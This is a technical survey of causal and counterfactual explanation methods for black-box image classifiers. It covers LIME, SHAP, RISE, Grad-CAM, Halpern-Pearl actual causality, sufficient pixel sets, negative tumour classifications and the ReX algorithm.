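# Causal and Counterfactual Explanations of Black-Box Image Classifiers, and How Faithful They Are

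## What can be learned about an image classifier by querying it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish", "ladybug" or "electric guitar". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. The numbers that control these operations, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures rather than derived from rules a programmer wrote. Explainable AI is the field that studies why such a network gave a particular picture a particular label. One branch does this without examining the network's internals. Researchers change the picture, run the classifier again and see whether the label changes.

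An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. It returns a confidence for each class, usually between 0 and 1, and the class with the highest confidence is the top label. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network returned "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. The top label was wrong, and it alone would not have shown how close "acoustic guitar" came.

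A query consists of sending the classifier one image and recording its output. An investigator can learn about the reasons for an output only by comparing outputs for images that differ in a known way. There are too many such images to try them all. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, and if each can be either shown or hidden, there are 2 to the power of 50,176 versions. Every method therefore tries a small selection, and its result depends partly on how it chooses them.

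### Levels of access

With black-box access, a person can send a classifier inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights, gradients or internal layers. With white-box access, they can see every layer. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for the cases in between, where the owner chooses to release some internal quantity. Its main example is the gradient, a list of numbers giving, for each input value, how fast the output would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the network's arithmetic, but someone who can only send queries has to estimate it by changing the input slightly and querying again.

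The borders between these levels are not settled. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts a model's sampling probabilities as grey-box information, whereas most work on image classifiers treats the confidence as an ordinary output. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of a developer's internal tests.

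Some methods depend on the classifier's confidence, which not every system returns. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes vision systems that companies offer as online services and that return only probabilities. A proprietary system can return even less, giving only the top label, which *Label Forensics* (2025), a paper on text classifiers, calls hard-label access. A method that checks only whether the label survived a change can still work with this access. A method that averages confidences loses most of its signal, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 that leaves the label in place looks the same as no change.

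### Explanations, masks and interventions

A post hoc explanation describes a trained model that was not designed to be interpretable. It is local if it concerns one image, and global if it concerns a whole class or the classifier's behaviour across a dataset. UNBOX is a global method. A language model writes a short description, an image generator produces an image from it, the classifier scores the image for the class under study, and the language model rewrites the description to raise the score. After many rounds, the method returns a list of words that strongly activate the class. The list can reveal an association that the class should not have, but it does not explain why a particular photograph received its label. Conversely, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters near one image may matter little overall.

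Local methods mostly work by masking, or replacing some pixels with a masking value such as black, grey, a blur or part of another image. Hiding one pixel at a time rarely changes the classifier's output, so many methods group neighbouring pixels of similar colour or texture into superpixels and hide or show each group as one unit. The usual display is a heat map, which overlays the picture with hotter colours where the method assigns higher scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, made one for a photograph of sheep in which a network had also found a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data held few black sheep. That is a reasonable guess, but the map shows only where in the picture the confusion arose.

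In the theory of causality, masking is an intervention because the experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. Pixels are well suited to intervention because, as Chockler and colleagues note, covering one part of an image file leaves the other pixels unchanged. The classifier's output on the masked image supports a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features and trace the common idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one.

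### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat beside a litter box, which a network classifies as "cat". A post hoc heat map may highlight the cat even though the network relied on the litter box. Such a map is plausible, because it convinces the viewer, but not faithful, because it misreports what the classifier did. Someone who trusted it would have no reason to expect the classifier to make mistakes on a photograph of a cat on a sofa, or of a litter box with no cat.

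Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be distinguished from plausibility. Their work is on language models, but the argument also applies to images. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility, as does comparison with an outline that a person drew around the object, because the outline reflects what that person thinks should matter. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) adds that if a classifier relies on the surroundings, a faithful map will mark them and score badly against the outline.

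Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to tell three tumour types apart on 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 patients. One version had an extra training objective, to keep its heat maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases with the extra objective, against 27% without it. Yet of three tests of what the network relied on, one favoured the new version, one favoured the old and one showed no difference. Earlier work had also found that the tumour type in this dataset is predictable from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so the better-placed maps might reassure a doctor for no good reason. The experiment used one dataset, one network design and one random seed, which is enough to show that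 heat maps can become better placed without becoming more faithful, but not how often this happens.

One way around the problem is to give a classifier a known shortcut and check whether heat maps find it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) does this with a marker added to images. On marked test images, two gradient-based maps peaked at the marker 96% and 100% of the time. On clean images, they peaked where the marker would have been 56% and 92% of the time. The textbook considers the second map more robust because the network stays sensitive to that spot even without the marker. However, a person who did not know about the marker would see only a highlighted patch over nothing in particular.

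Lobet and Chiaromonte conclude that every post hoc explanation is a rationalisation, and they propose networks that build each prediction directly from its explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that claims of "inherent" interpretability also need testing. They doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can match it on every input, so they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, to be established for particular models and kinds of input. The charge of rationalisation is stronger against claims about a network's inner reasoning than against a report that masking certain pixels changed the label, because that report is true however the network reached its decision.

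### Five methods and their outputs

Three widely used methods need only queries. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, divides the image into superpixels, greys out random selections of them and queries the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's confidences, with copies closer to the original counting for more in the fit. The sum has one weight per superpixel, and these weights are the explanation.

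*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features of an image as the players. A feature's share is the change in the classifier's output when that feature is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Kernel SHAP estimates these shares from queries, while Deep SHAP is faster but uses the network's internal structure.

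RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, multiplies the image by many random, soft-edged masks. It scores each pixel by the classifier's average confidence over the masks that left that pixel visible, so it needs no superpixels.

LIME and Kernel SHAP, as their inventors define them, can operate in black-box settings because they need only the classifier's output for each altered picture. Carnemolla and colleagues are therefore wrong about these two methods when they write that LIME and SHAP cannot operate in such settings.

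The other two methods need more access to the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which moves in steps along a straight line from a baseline, typically a black image, to the real image. It averages the gradient over these steps, then multiplies each pixel value's average gradient by the difference between that value in the real image and in the baseline.

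Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. It weights each detector map from the last such layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values.

All five outputs usually reach the user as a coloured overlay, which makes them look more alike than they are.

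| Method | Access needed | What receives a score | Sign of the scores | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Queries | Superpixel | Positive or negative | Roughly the confidence, after adding a constant |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries | Superpixel or other chosen feature | Positive or negative | The output minus its expected value with no feature known |
| RISE | Queries | Pixel | Never negative | No fixed total |
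| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Each colour value of each pixel | Positive or negative | The output minus the output on the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and the last convolutional layer | Cell of a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in some networks | Never negative | No fixed total |

Sundararajan and colleagues compare two attribution methods on a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are 0 at the baseline, and the input has 1 for the first and 3 for the second, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to the first number, because the first is the smaller along the straight path from baseline to input, and so only changes in it affect the output. The Shapley value attributes half the rise to each number, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0, while changing both raises it to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call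 the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

The same example shows how much the scales differ. If RISE hid each number half the time, it too would give each a score of one half. But it would give a third number with no influence a score of one quarter, which is the average output over all the masks. Integrated Gradients gives the second number a score of zero, yet resetting that number to its baseline changes the output from 1 to 0. So a low score does not guarantee that a feature can be removed without changing the output.

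Explanation methods can therefore be expected to disagree on real images. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compares Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps of the same blood-smear images by their overlap, the area two maps share divided by the area they cover together. Overlap between pairs of methods ranged from 0.48 to 0.63. In one image, Grad-CAM marked a staining artefact at the edge, LIME marked the parasite, and SHAP's scores were diffuse. The study proposes sending cases with low overlap to a human, which is sensible, but low overlap does not show which map is faulty, and there may not be a faulty one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of this family defines "importance" through hidden choices, such as what an absent feature looks like, and that a heat map means little unless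 those choices are reported with it. They add that most such scores are not causal effects without further assumptions.

### What keeps the label, and what would change it

Querying an image classifier can show whether a set of pixels is enough to produce its label, and whether the label changes without them. A heat map leaves its reader to guess at both. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) separates the two tests. The first keeps the set, masks everything else and checks whether the label stays the same. ReX, a tool that Chockler and colleagues built, searches for small sets that pass this test. The second masks the set, keeps everything else and checks whether the label changes. Other methods also show what would change the label, but they make realistic edits to the image until the classifier relabels it, instead of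 masking pixels.

Part of an image can be enough to keep a label without being necessary for it. If a photograph shows two cats, either one may be enough to keep the label "cat", in which case masking only one of them doesn't change the label.

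## When is a set of pixels the cause of a classification?

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, which counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the photograph of two cats, neither cat passes this test, because removing one leaves the other to produce the same label. Yet the label plainly depends on the cats. Research on actual causality, the study of what caused one particular event rather than what usually causes events of that kind, has produced definitions that handle such cases. The definition of a sufficient pixel set comes from this work.

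### Variables, equations and contexts

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has a structural equation that determines its value. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives the example X = U + Y. If U is 2 and Y is 3, then X is 5. The equation works in only one direction, so changing Y changes X, but setting X to 7 leaves Y at 3.

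A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context determines the value of every other variable. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with the chosen value, and the remaining equations give the consequences.

Suppose that an image of a bus divides into four regions, A, B, C and D. Each region has a variable that is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is masked. A fifth variable, O, is 1 if the classifier still returns "bus" and 0 if it returns anything else. Someone queries all 16 versions of the image and finds that the label survives whenever C is visible, and also whenever A and B are both visible, but not otherwise. The structural equation for O is therefore:

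O = 1 if C = 1, or if A = 1 and B = 1; otherwise O = 0.

The context settles which regions are visible before anyone intervenes. In the full image all four are visible and O is 1.

Nearly the same thing can happen with a real photograph. Chockler and colleagues ran ReX on a picture of a bus with a person blocking the middle. The rear tyre alone was enough to produce the label, but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

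### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2005, and Halpern revised it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The work on image classifiers uses the revised version. It has three conditions, which together define when the fact that some variables X had the values x caused an event in a given context:

- AC1: X did have the values x, and the event did happen.
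- AC2: There are other values for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that giving X those other values, while holding W at the values it actually had, prevents the event.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X would do for AC2.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. W matters when one potential cause preempts another. Chockler and Halpern use an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Had she not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so her throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Holding facts fixed does not make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

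In the full image of the bus, masking C alone leaves A and B visible, so the label stays and C fails AC2. Holding other regions at their actual values doesn't change this, because they are already visible. Masking A and C together removes the label, but masking either alone does not, so {A, C} is an actual cause. The same is true of {B, C}. These are the only causes, so D belongs to none. {A, B} fails because C is still visible, and any larger set that removes the label contains one of the two causes and so violates AC3.

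C is only part of a cause under Halpern's revised definition, even though it can produce the label by itself. Halpern noted that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under this definition. He also proved that every such part is a cause under the two earlier versions, so A, B and C would each be a cause under those. He wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any version is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

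### Explanations across several contexts

An actual cause belongs to one context. Halpern's definition of an explanation covers a whole set of contexts, called K, which stands for the possibilities that the person asking has in mind. The fact that X has the values x explains an event relative to K under these conditions:

- EX1, necessity: In every context in K where X has the values x and the event happens, at least one variable in X belongs to an actual cause of the event. The rest of that cause may lie outside X.
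- EX1, sufficiency: In every context in K, setting X to x makes the event happen.
- EX2: No smaller part of X meets EX1.
- EX3: In at least one context in K, X has the values x and the event happens.

Let K be the 16 versions of the bus image. Making C visible produces the label in all of them. Wherever C is visible, it is also an actual cause by itself or, if A and B are both visible, part of one with either A or B. So {C} is an explanation. {A, B} is another, because making both visible always produces the label, while making only one of them visible does not always produce it.

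The explanations of the label are thus {C} and {A, B}, while its actual causes in the full image are {A, C} and {B, C}. They differ because an explanation only has to be sufficient for the label, while changing a cause has to disrupt every sufficient set at once.

Few explanations of a real classifier hold in every context, so Halpern also defined partial explanations. The goodness of a partial explanation is a pair of probabilities, (α, β). The first, α, is the probability that the necessity condition holds, among contexts where X has the values x and the event happens. The second, β, is the probability that setting X to x makes the event happen. A full explanation has goodness (1, 1).

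Suppose that all 16 versions are equally likely. If we make A visible, the label appears unless B and C are both hidden, so β for A by itself is 3/4. Six versions have A visible and keep the label. In four of them B is also visible, and A belongs to an actual cause. In the other two B is hidden and C is enough for the label by itself, so α is 4/6, or 2/3. For D, α is 0 and β is 5/8. Its β is that high only because 10 of the 16 versions keep the label anyway. D also fails the minimality condition, since the empty set does just as well.

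### The two-layer model and sufficient pixel sets

Chockler and colleagues build the same kind of model for any classifier and any image, with one variable per pixel instead of one per region. The pixel variables form the first layer. The second layer is the single variable O, whose equation consists of masking the image as the pixel variables specify, querying the classifier and comparing the new label with the original. That one equation covers all of the network's internal layers, so the model needs only black-box access.

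Two contexts matter most. In one, every pixel is visible, which gives the original image. In the other, every pixel is masked, which gives a blank. A sufficient pixel set is a set of pixels that meets two conditions:

- EXIM1: Starting from the blank image, making the pixels in the set visible gives O = 1.
- EXIM2: No strict subset of the set meets EXIM1.

For the bus, the sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B}. EXIM2 requires that nothing can be dropped from a set, not that the set be the smallest in the image, so {A, B} counts even though it is larger than {C}. If the classifier returns the original label for the blank image, the only sufficient set is the empty one.

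These conditions follow from the definition of actual cause if one starts from the blank image and asks why the label is missing. Chockler and colleagues prove that a set of pixels is sufficient exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of O = 0 in the blank image, provided the blank image has a different label from the original. AC1 holds because all the pixels are masked and the label is absent. AC2 requires a change that restores the label. Unmasking one pixel does not affect any other, so W can be empty and AC2 becomes EXIM1. AC3 becomes EXIM2. A sufficient pixel set is therefore a cause of the label's absence from the blank image, while the causes of its presence in the full image are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are known in this literature as necessary pixel sets.

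EXIM1 and EXIM2 contain no separate necessity condition. A theorem by Chockler and Halpern shows why Halpern's broader definition does not need one either, if K includes every masking and pixels do not affect each other. If a set X always produces the label when visible, and some masking removes the label, then we can shrink that masking until every pixel still masked is needed to remove the label. At least one of those pixels must be in X, because otherwise X would be fully visible and the label would remain. So some pixel of X belongs to an actual cause, as the necessity condition requires.

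EXIM1 is much weaker than sufficiency in Halpern's sense, however, because it tests the pixels against a single background. Pixels that are enough on their own may stop being enough when more of the same image is visible. A classifier for which this never happens is called monotonic. The bus example is monotonic by construction, but Kelly and Chockler show that real image classifiers are not. They found a small set of pixels that a ResNet50, a widely used network, labelled "ladybug", the same label it gave the whole photograph. Adding a few more pixels from that photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

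Suppose the classifier in the bus example returned "truck" when C and D were visible and A and B were hidden, with everything else as before. {C} would still be a sufficient pixel set, because C on a blank background still gives "bus". But it would no longer be an explanation relative to all 16 versions, because the version with only C and D visible gives "truck".

The ladybug is a counterexample to Chockler and Halpern's claim that the sets extracted from ordinary heat maps match Halpern's definition when K contains the original image and all partial coverings of it. The claim depends on the assumption that classifiers are monotonic, because the blank background is only one of an astronomical number of tests that a set must pass.

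Kelly and Chockler define a stricter notion, the multi-context sufficient explanation, which must keep the label against each of several backgrounds, including other images. Logic-based methods are stricter still, requiring features that guarantee the label whatever values all the other features take, but Kelly and Chockler point out that computing these efficiently requires a monotonic or linear model. Chockler and colleagues chose the single blank background deliberately, arguing that sets which must work regardless of the other pixels give much less intuitive results. As evidence, they cite the output of Anchors, an earlier method of that kind. This is a reason to prefer small sets for display, but those sets may not keep the label on other backgrounds, so "these pixels are enough" should be read as "these pixels are enough on this background".

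### Responsibility

A pixel's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, or zero if no sufficient set does. If each region counts as one unit, C has responsibility 1, A and B have 1/2 each, and D has 0. The values are tiny for individual pixels, because every pixel in a sufficient set of 1,500 has a responsibility of at least 1/1,500, and often exactly that.

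The idea of degrees of responsibility goes back to Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), in which each person who voted for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Under Halpern's later version of the measure, responsibility is one divided by the number of variables that have to be changed or held fixed to show that the outcome depends on the cause. At 6–5, the result is reversed if one of the winner's voters switches sides, so each of the six has responsibility 1. At 11–0, six voters have to switch, so each of the eleven has responsibility 1/6.

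Chockler and colleagues show that their measure agrees with this older one when the starting point is the blank image. Starting from the full image of the bus gives different numbers. Both actual causes then have two members, so A, B and C all have responsibility 1/2, and C no longer scores highest. C's higher score from the blank image reflects how easily it restores the label there, but doesn't measure how easily one could remove the label from the photograph.

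The example is small enough for an exact comparison between responsibility and other methods' scores. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) interprets a LIME weight as an estimate of how much β changes when a feature switches from one value to another. If all 16 versions count equally, C's weight is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, because the label remains in every version with C visible and in a quarter of those with C hidden. A region's Shapley value here is the share of orderings in which adding that region produces the label.

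| Region | Responsibility | Goodness (α, β) by itself | LIME weight, all versions equal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | (2/3, 3/4) | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/2 | (2/3, 3/4) | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | (1, 1) | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| D | 0 | (0, 5/8) | 0 | 0 |

All the measures rank C first and D last, but none of the single-region scores shows that A and B work only as a pair. A reader who saw 1/2 for both might guess it, but A and B would get the same scores if each needed a different partner. Identifying the pair requires the sufficient sets themselves, which tools can only approximate for an image of ordinary size.

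### A dispute over the necessity condition

Mothilal and colleagues were the first to apply Halpern's framework to methods such as LIME and SHAP, though they used tabular data about people rather than images. They asked whether the features those methods rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. On two standard datasets about income and credit, they found more inputs that reversed the prediction by altering the features outside the top three than by altering any of the top three. On hospital data with more than 200 features, LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint as most important, while SHAP ranked demographic features highest.

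Chockler and Halpern accept these results but argue that they rest on a definition that is not Halpern's. Mothilal and colleagues require that, in each context, some subset of the explanation be an actual cause by itself. Halpern requires only that some member of the explanation belong to an actual cause, which may also include members outside the explanation.

Chockler and Halpern show that the difference matters using an election with three voters, in which a candidate needs only one vote to win. Intuitively, "the first voter voted for the candidate" explains the victory, and it counts as an explanation under Halpern's definition. But if the third voter also voted for the candidate, the first vote is not a cause by itself, since the candidate would have won without it. Under the stricter requirement, the only explanation is that all three voted for the candidate.

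Chockler and Halpern make the same point with a picture of a cat. A tool might find that any one of three sets of features is enough for the label: the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Each set seems an acceptable explanation, but Chockler and Halpern write that only all three together would qualify under the stricter requirement.

The bus example shows that this last statement is slightly too strong. If causes have to pass the but-for test, the stricter requirement gives {A, C} and {B, C} as the explanations, not {A, B, C}. An explanation needs one complete route to the label and enough of the other route to break it. The practical objection still holds, because a user who asked what was enough for "bus" would get C together with a region that C does not need.

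The objection also depends on how one reads "actual cause". Mothilal and colleagues' definition, as worded, allows the variables in W to take any values, not just their actual ones. The first vote is then an actual cause, because it decides the election when the other two votes are set to zero. The voting example is therefore a problem only if the stricter requirement is combined with Halpern's own definition of cause or with but-for causes. Chockler and Halpern regard the loose wording as an oversight that matters little, because Mothilal and colleagues focus on but-for causes.

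Mothilal and colleagues also take K to be all possible inputs, whereas Halpern lets the person asking choose it. This choice can change the answer. Chockler and Halpern imagine a collection in which every picture shows a whole cat, and ask whether the head explains the label. If the body alone is always enough for the label, changing only the head never changes it, so α for that change is zero. If K also includes pictures in which only the head is visible, α is above zero. The classifier is the same in both cases, so a value of α or β means little unless it is reported with the contexts and their probabilities.

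### Are pixels causally independent?

The proofs above assume that pixels are causally independent, meaning that setting some of them has no effect on the others. The January 2024 preprint of *Explaining Image Classifiers* states this assumption without comment. In the version published later that year, Chockler and Halpern add that it is "non-trivial" and in general untrue, because if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They adopt it because it makes explanations much easier to extract.

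Chockler and colleagues (2026) argue more firmly that independence is an accurate description of images, not just a convenient approximation. They reason that a classifier works on data, not on the thing the data depicts. In their view, the correlation between ear and eye comes from the real world, and masking the ear in the file merely disrupts it. As part of their evidence, they pasted random patches of colour onto a set of photographs, each of which remained a valid input.

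The two positions concern different questions. One is what the classifier would return for this file with these pixels masked. Independence is true by construction in this case, because the experimenter sets each pixel separately. The other question is what the classifier would have returned if the cat had had no ears. Independence is then false, since a cat without ears would have differed in other ways, and so would the photograph. Sufficient pixel sets are relevant only to the question about the file. The defence is sound for that purpose, but it does not justify reading the result as a statement about cats.

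Chockler and colleagues concede that independence may fail for concept bottleneck models and others that claim to learn causes and not just correlations, and that explanations assuming independence might be inaccurate for these models. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "has wings" or "has a yellow beak", and then computes the label from that list. They do not explain how the inaccuracy would arise. One can still mask the pixels separately, so the problem is most likely with the concepts, which may depend on each other and which a causal model with only pixels and a label leaves out.

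Chockler and Halpern illustrate dependence between pixels with an imaginary image that has two coupled pixels. Both have power, but when the first is on it switches the second off, and the classifier returns "active" if either is on. The story of Suzy and Billy has the same structure. Turning off the first pixel would let the second come on, and the label would stay "active", so the label does not depend on the first pixel in the but-for sense, even though that pixel is its actual cause. Existing tools would correctly name the first pixel, but only because the second happens to be off in the image they receive. Chockler and Halpern say that no current approach handles such dependencies, and that good explanations will have to take them into account.

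### Explaining "no tumour"

The definitions fit less naturally when a label means that something is absent, as is often the case with medical classifiers. If a network labels a brain scan "no tumour", it is not obvious which pixels could be the cause.

A search for sufficient pixel sets can fail to explain a "no tumour" classification. Tumours appear light on the scans that Chockler and Halpern discuss, so a classifier may well return "no tumour" for a scan masked entirely in black. The empty set is then sufficient, and the explanation contains no pixels.

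Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition can nevertheless handle absence without change. Pixels explain "no tumour" if giving them their actual values makes that output highly likely, and if at least one of them belongs to a minimal set of pixels whose alteration would produce "tumour". In the bus example, suppose that all four regions are masked and the question is why the classifier does not return "bus". Relative to the 16 versions, the explanations are that A and C are masked, or that B and C are, since masking either pair blocks both routes to the label. An explanation of absence has to rule out every way the thing could have been present, so it will usually be spread more widely than an explanation of presence.

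High α and β can also be misleading when one outcome is rare. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, and far fewer have one at any given time. If the probabilities behind α and β come from scans of the general population, almost any single pixel has a high β, because nearly every scan with that pixel value is classified as "no tumour". Its α can also be high if the pixel belongs to a group that would produce "tumour" when altered. The pixel then scores well on both measures, even though one pixel is no reason to believe that a brain is healthy.

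Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. The definition stays the same, but the result depends on the choice of patients and thresholds, which someone with medical knowledge has to make.

They compare the result to how a radiologist explains a negative finding to a colleague, by pointing to the most suspicious regions and saying why each is harmless. Restricting K to contexts in which only those regions are visible, or accepting a smaller β, would focus the explanation in the same way. Knowledge of tumours can also simplify it. Tumours are light on the scan, so if none is smaller than a certain size, a net of dark grey patches closer together than that size leaves no room for one. This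 would not work for explaining why a picture contains no cat, since cats come in many colours.

In 2024 Chockler and Halpern knew of no tool that could explain negative classifications, such as a finding of no tumour. Existing black-box tools rank pixels by importance and collect them from the top of the ranking, but a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious pixel to rank first. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) presents a definition and an algorithm, implemented in a tool called nito and tested on several medical datasets with solid tumours. The algorithm needs only query access to the classifier. It computes a template in advance from the classifier and the dataset, then projects it onto each new scan.

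This reduces the computation needed when a doctor wants an explanation. Much of the explanation is also prepared before the scan is taken, so it reflects what the classifier generally needs to report a tumour. That suits a question about absence, where the relevant evidence is by definition not in the image, but it makes the result less specific to the individual scan than a sufficient pixel set. Kelly, Chockler and Blake discuss differences between their theory and implementation, and suggest that the method could be extended to images other than tumour scans.

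A year later, Kelly and Chockler took a different approach in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026). They and their colleagues write that sufficient pixel sets can be computed for negative scans but are "less insightful" there, because masking is a way of locating a tumour and the classifier has found none. For these scans they build counterfactual images by looking for a small change that makes the classifier report a tumour. One of their examples is a brain scan with a tumour that the classifier missed. An edit that changes the output to "tumour" at least shows a doctor what the classifier would have responded to, while a set of pixels sufficient for "no tumour" would not show what it had failed to respond to.

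## How does a program find the responsible pixels with queries alone?

A program can test whether a set of pixels is enough for a label with one query, but testing whether the set is also minimal can take far more. Any smaller part of the set might also be enough, and a set of 100 pixels has about 10 to the power of 30 subsets. If the classifier were monotonic, meaning that revealing more pixels never lost the label, 100 queries would be enough. The program could hide each pixel in turn, and if the label disappeared every time, no smaller part of the set could produce it. But real classifiers are not monotonic, so a set that loses the label when one pixel is hidden may regain it when a second is hidden too.

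### Why exact answers are out of reach

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" does. Deciding whether a pixel set is sufficient is in co-NP, because a "no" can be shown either by one query in which the set does not produce the label or by a smaller part of the set that does.

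Chockler and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of pixels is minimal and sufficient for the label is co-NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem in the class co-NP. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for such a problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses a standard co-NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula is false for every assignment of true and false to its variables. Each variable becomes a pixel, and an artificial classifier returns the label when either the formula is true or every pixel is visible, but not both. If the formula can never be true, only the full image produces the label, so the set of all pixels is minimal. If the formula can be true, either a smaller set also produces the label or the full image fails to. A fast test for minimal sufficient sets would therefore solve the logic problem. This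 is a worst-case result about a contrived classifier, and it does not show how hard the problem is for a typical photograph.

Two earlier papers from the same research group, *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) and *Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), instead classify the problem as DP-complete. A problem in DP combines an NP question with a co-NP question and requires a "yes" to both. No problem can be complete for both DP and co-NP unless NP and co-NP are the same class, which few researchers believe.

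The earlier papers took their result from *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2003), which studied causal models in which variables can influence one another. Showing that something is a cause in such a model can require searching for the right other variables to set, and that search is the NP half. In a model with only pixels and a label, one query replaces the search, because no other variables need to be held fixed and each pixel has only one masked value. Only the co-NP half remains, so the later papers have the right complexity class for sufficient pixel sets.

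A third label, NP-complete, applies to a different problem, deciding whether something is an actual cause in a model with two-valued variables. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, credit Eiter and Lukasiewicz with proving this under an older definition of cause. The 2021 paper applies the label to deciding whether a single pixel is a cause. Under the current definition of a sufficient set, checking a single pixel takes only two queries, one with that pixel visible and one with the image blank.

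Kelly and Chockler extend co-NP-completeness to necessary and complete pixel sets, and to sets that must keep the label on several backgrounds. Their proof for several backgrounds works if the backgrounds are listed explicitly. If the backgrounds include every possible masking, even confirming that a smaller set works could take exponentially many queries. The problem then has the DP form again, because the set must work on every background, and removing any one of its pixels must make it fail on at least one background.

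### One run of ReX

ReX avoids the exhaustive search by first ranking the pixels roughly and then testing only sets that follow the ranking. With the default settings of the version published in June 2026, it proceeds as follows:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles, which serve as superpixels.
2. Query the classifier on every combination of visible superpixels, with the others masked. There are 15 combinations besides the blank image, and the output for the whole image is already known, which leaves 14 queries.
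3. Give each superpixel a responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that contains it.
4. Take the combination with the smallest area that kept the label, and split its superpixels into four in the same way. Continue until a superpixel has fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts have the same responsibility.
5. Divide each superpixel's responsibility evenly among its pixels. Repeat everything from 20 random starts and average the results.
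6. Rank the pixels by their average. Starting from a blank image, reveal them in that order until the label returns.

Suppose the first split of a 224 by 224 image gives four rectangles: A with 12,000 pixels, B with 14,880, C with 10,400 and D with 12,896. Suppose also that they behave like the regions of the bus, so the label stays the same whenever C is visible or A and B are both visible. The label therefore stays the same in nine of the 14 combinations. C gets responsibility 1, A and B get 1/2 each, and D gets 0.

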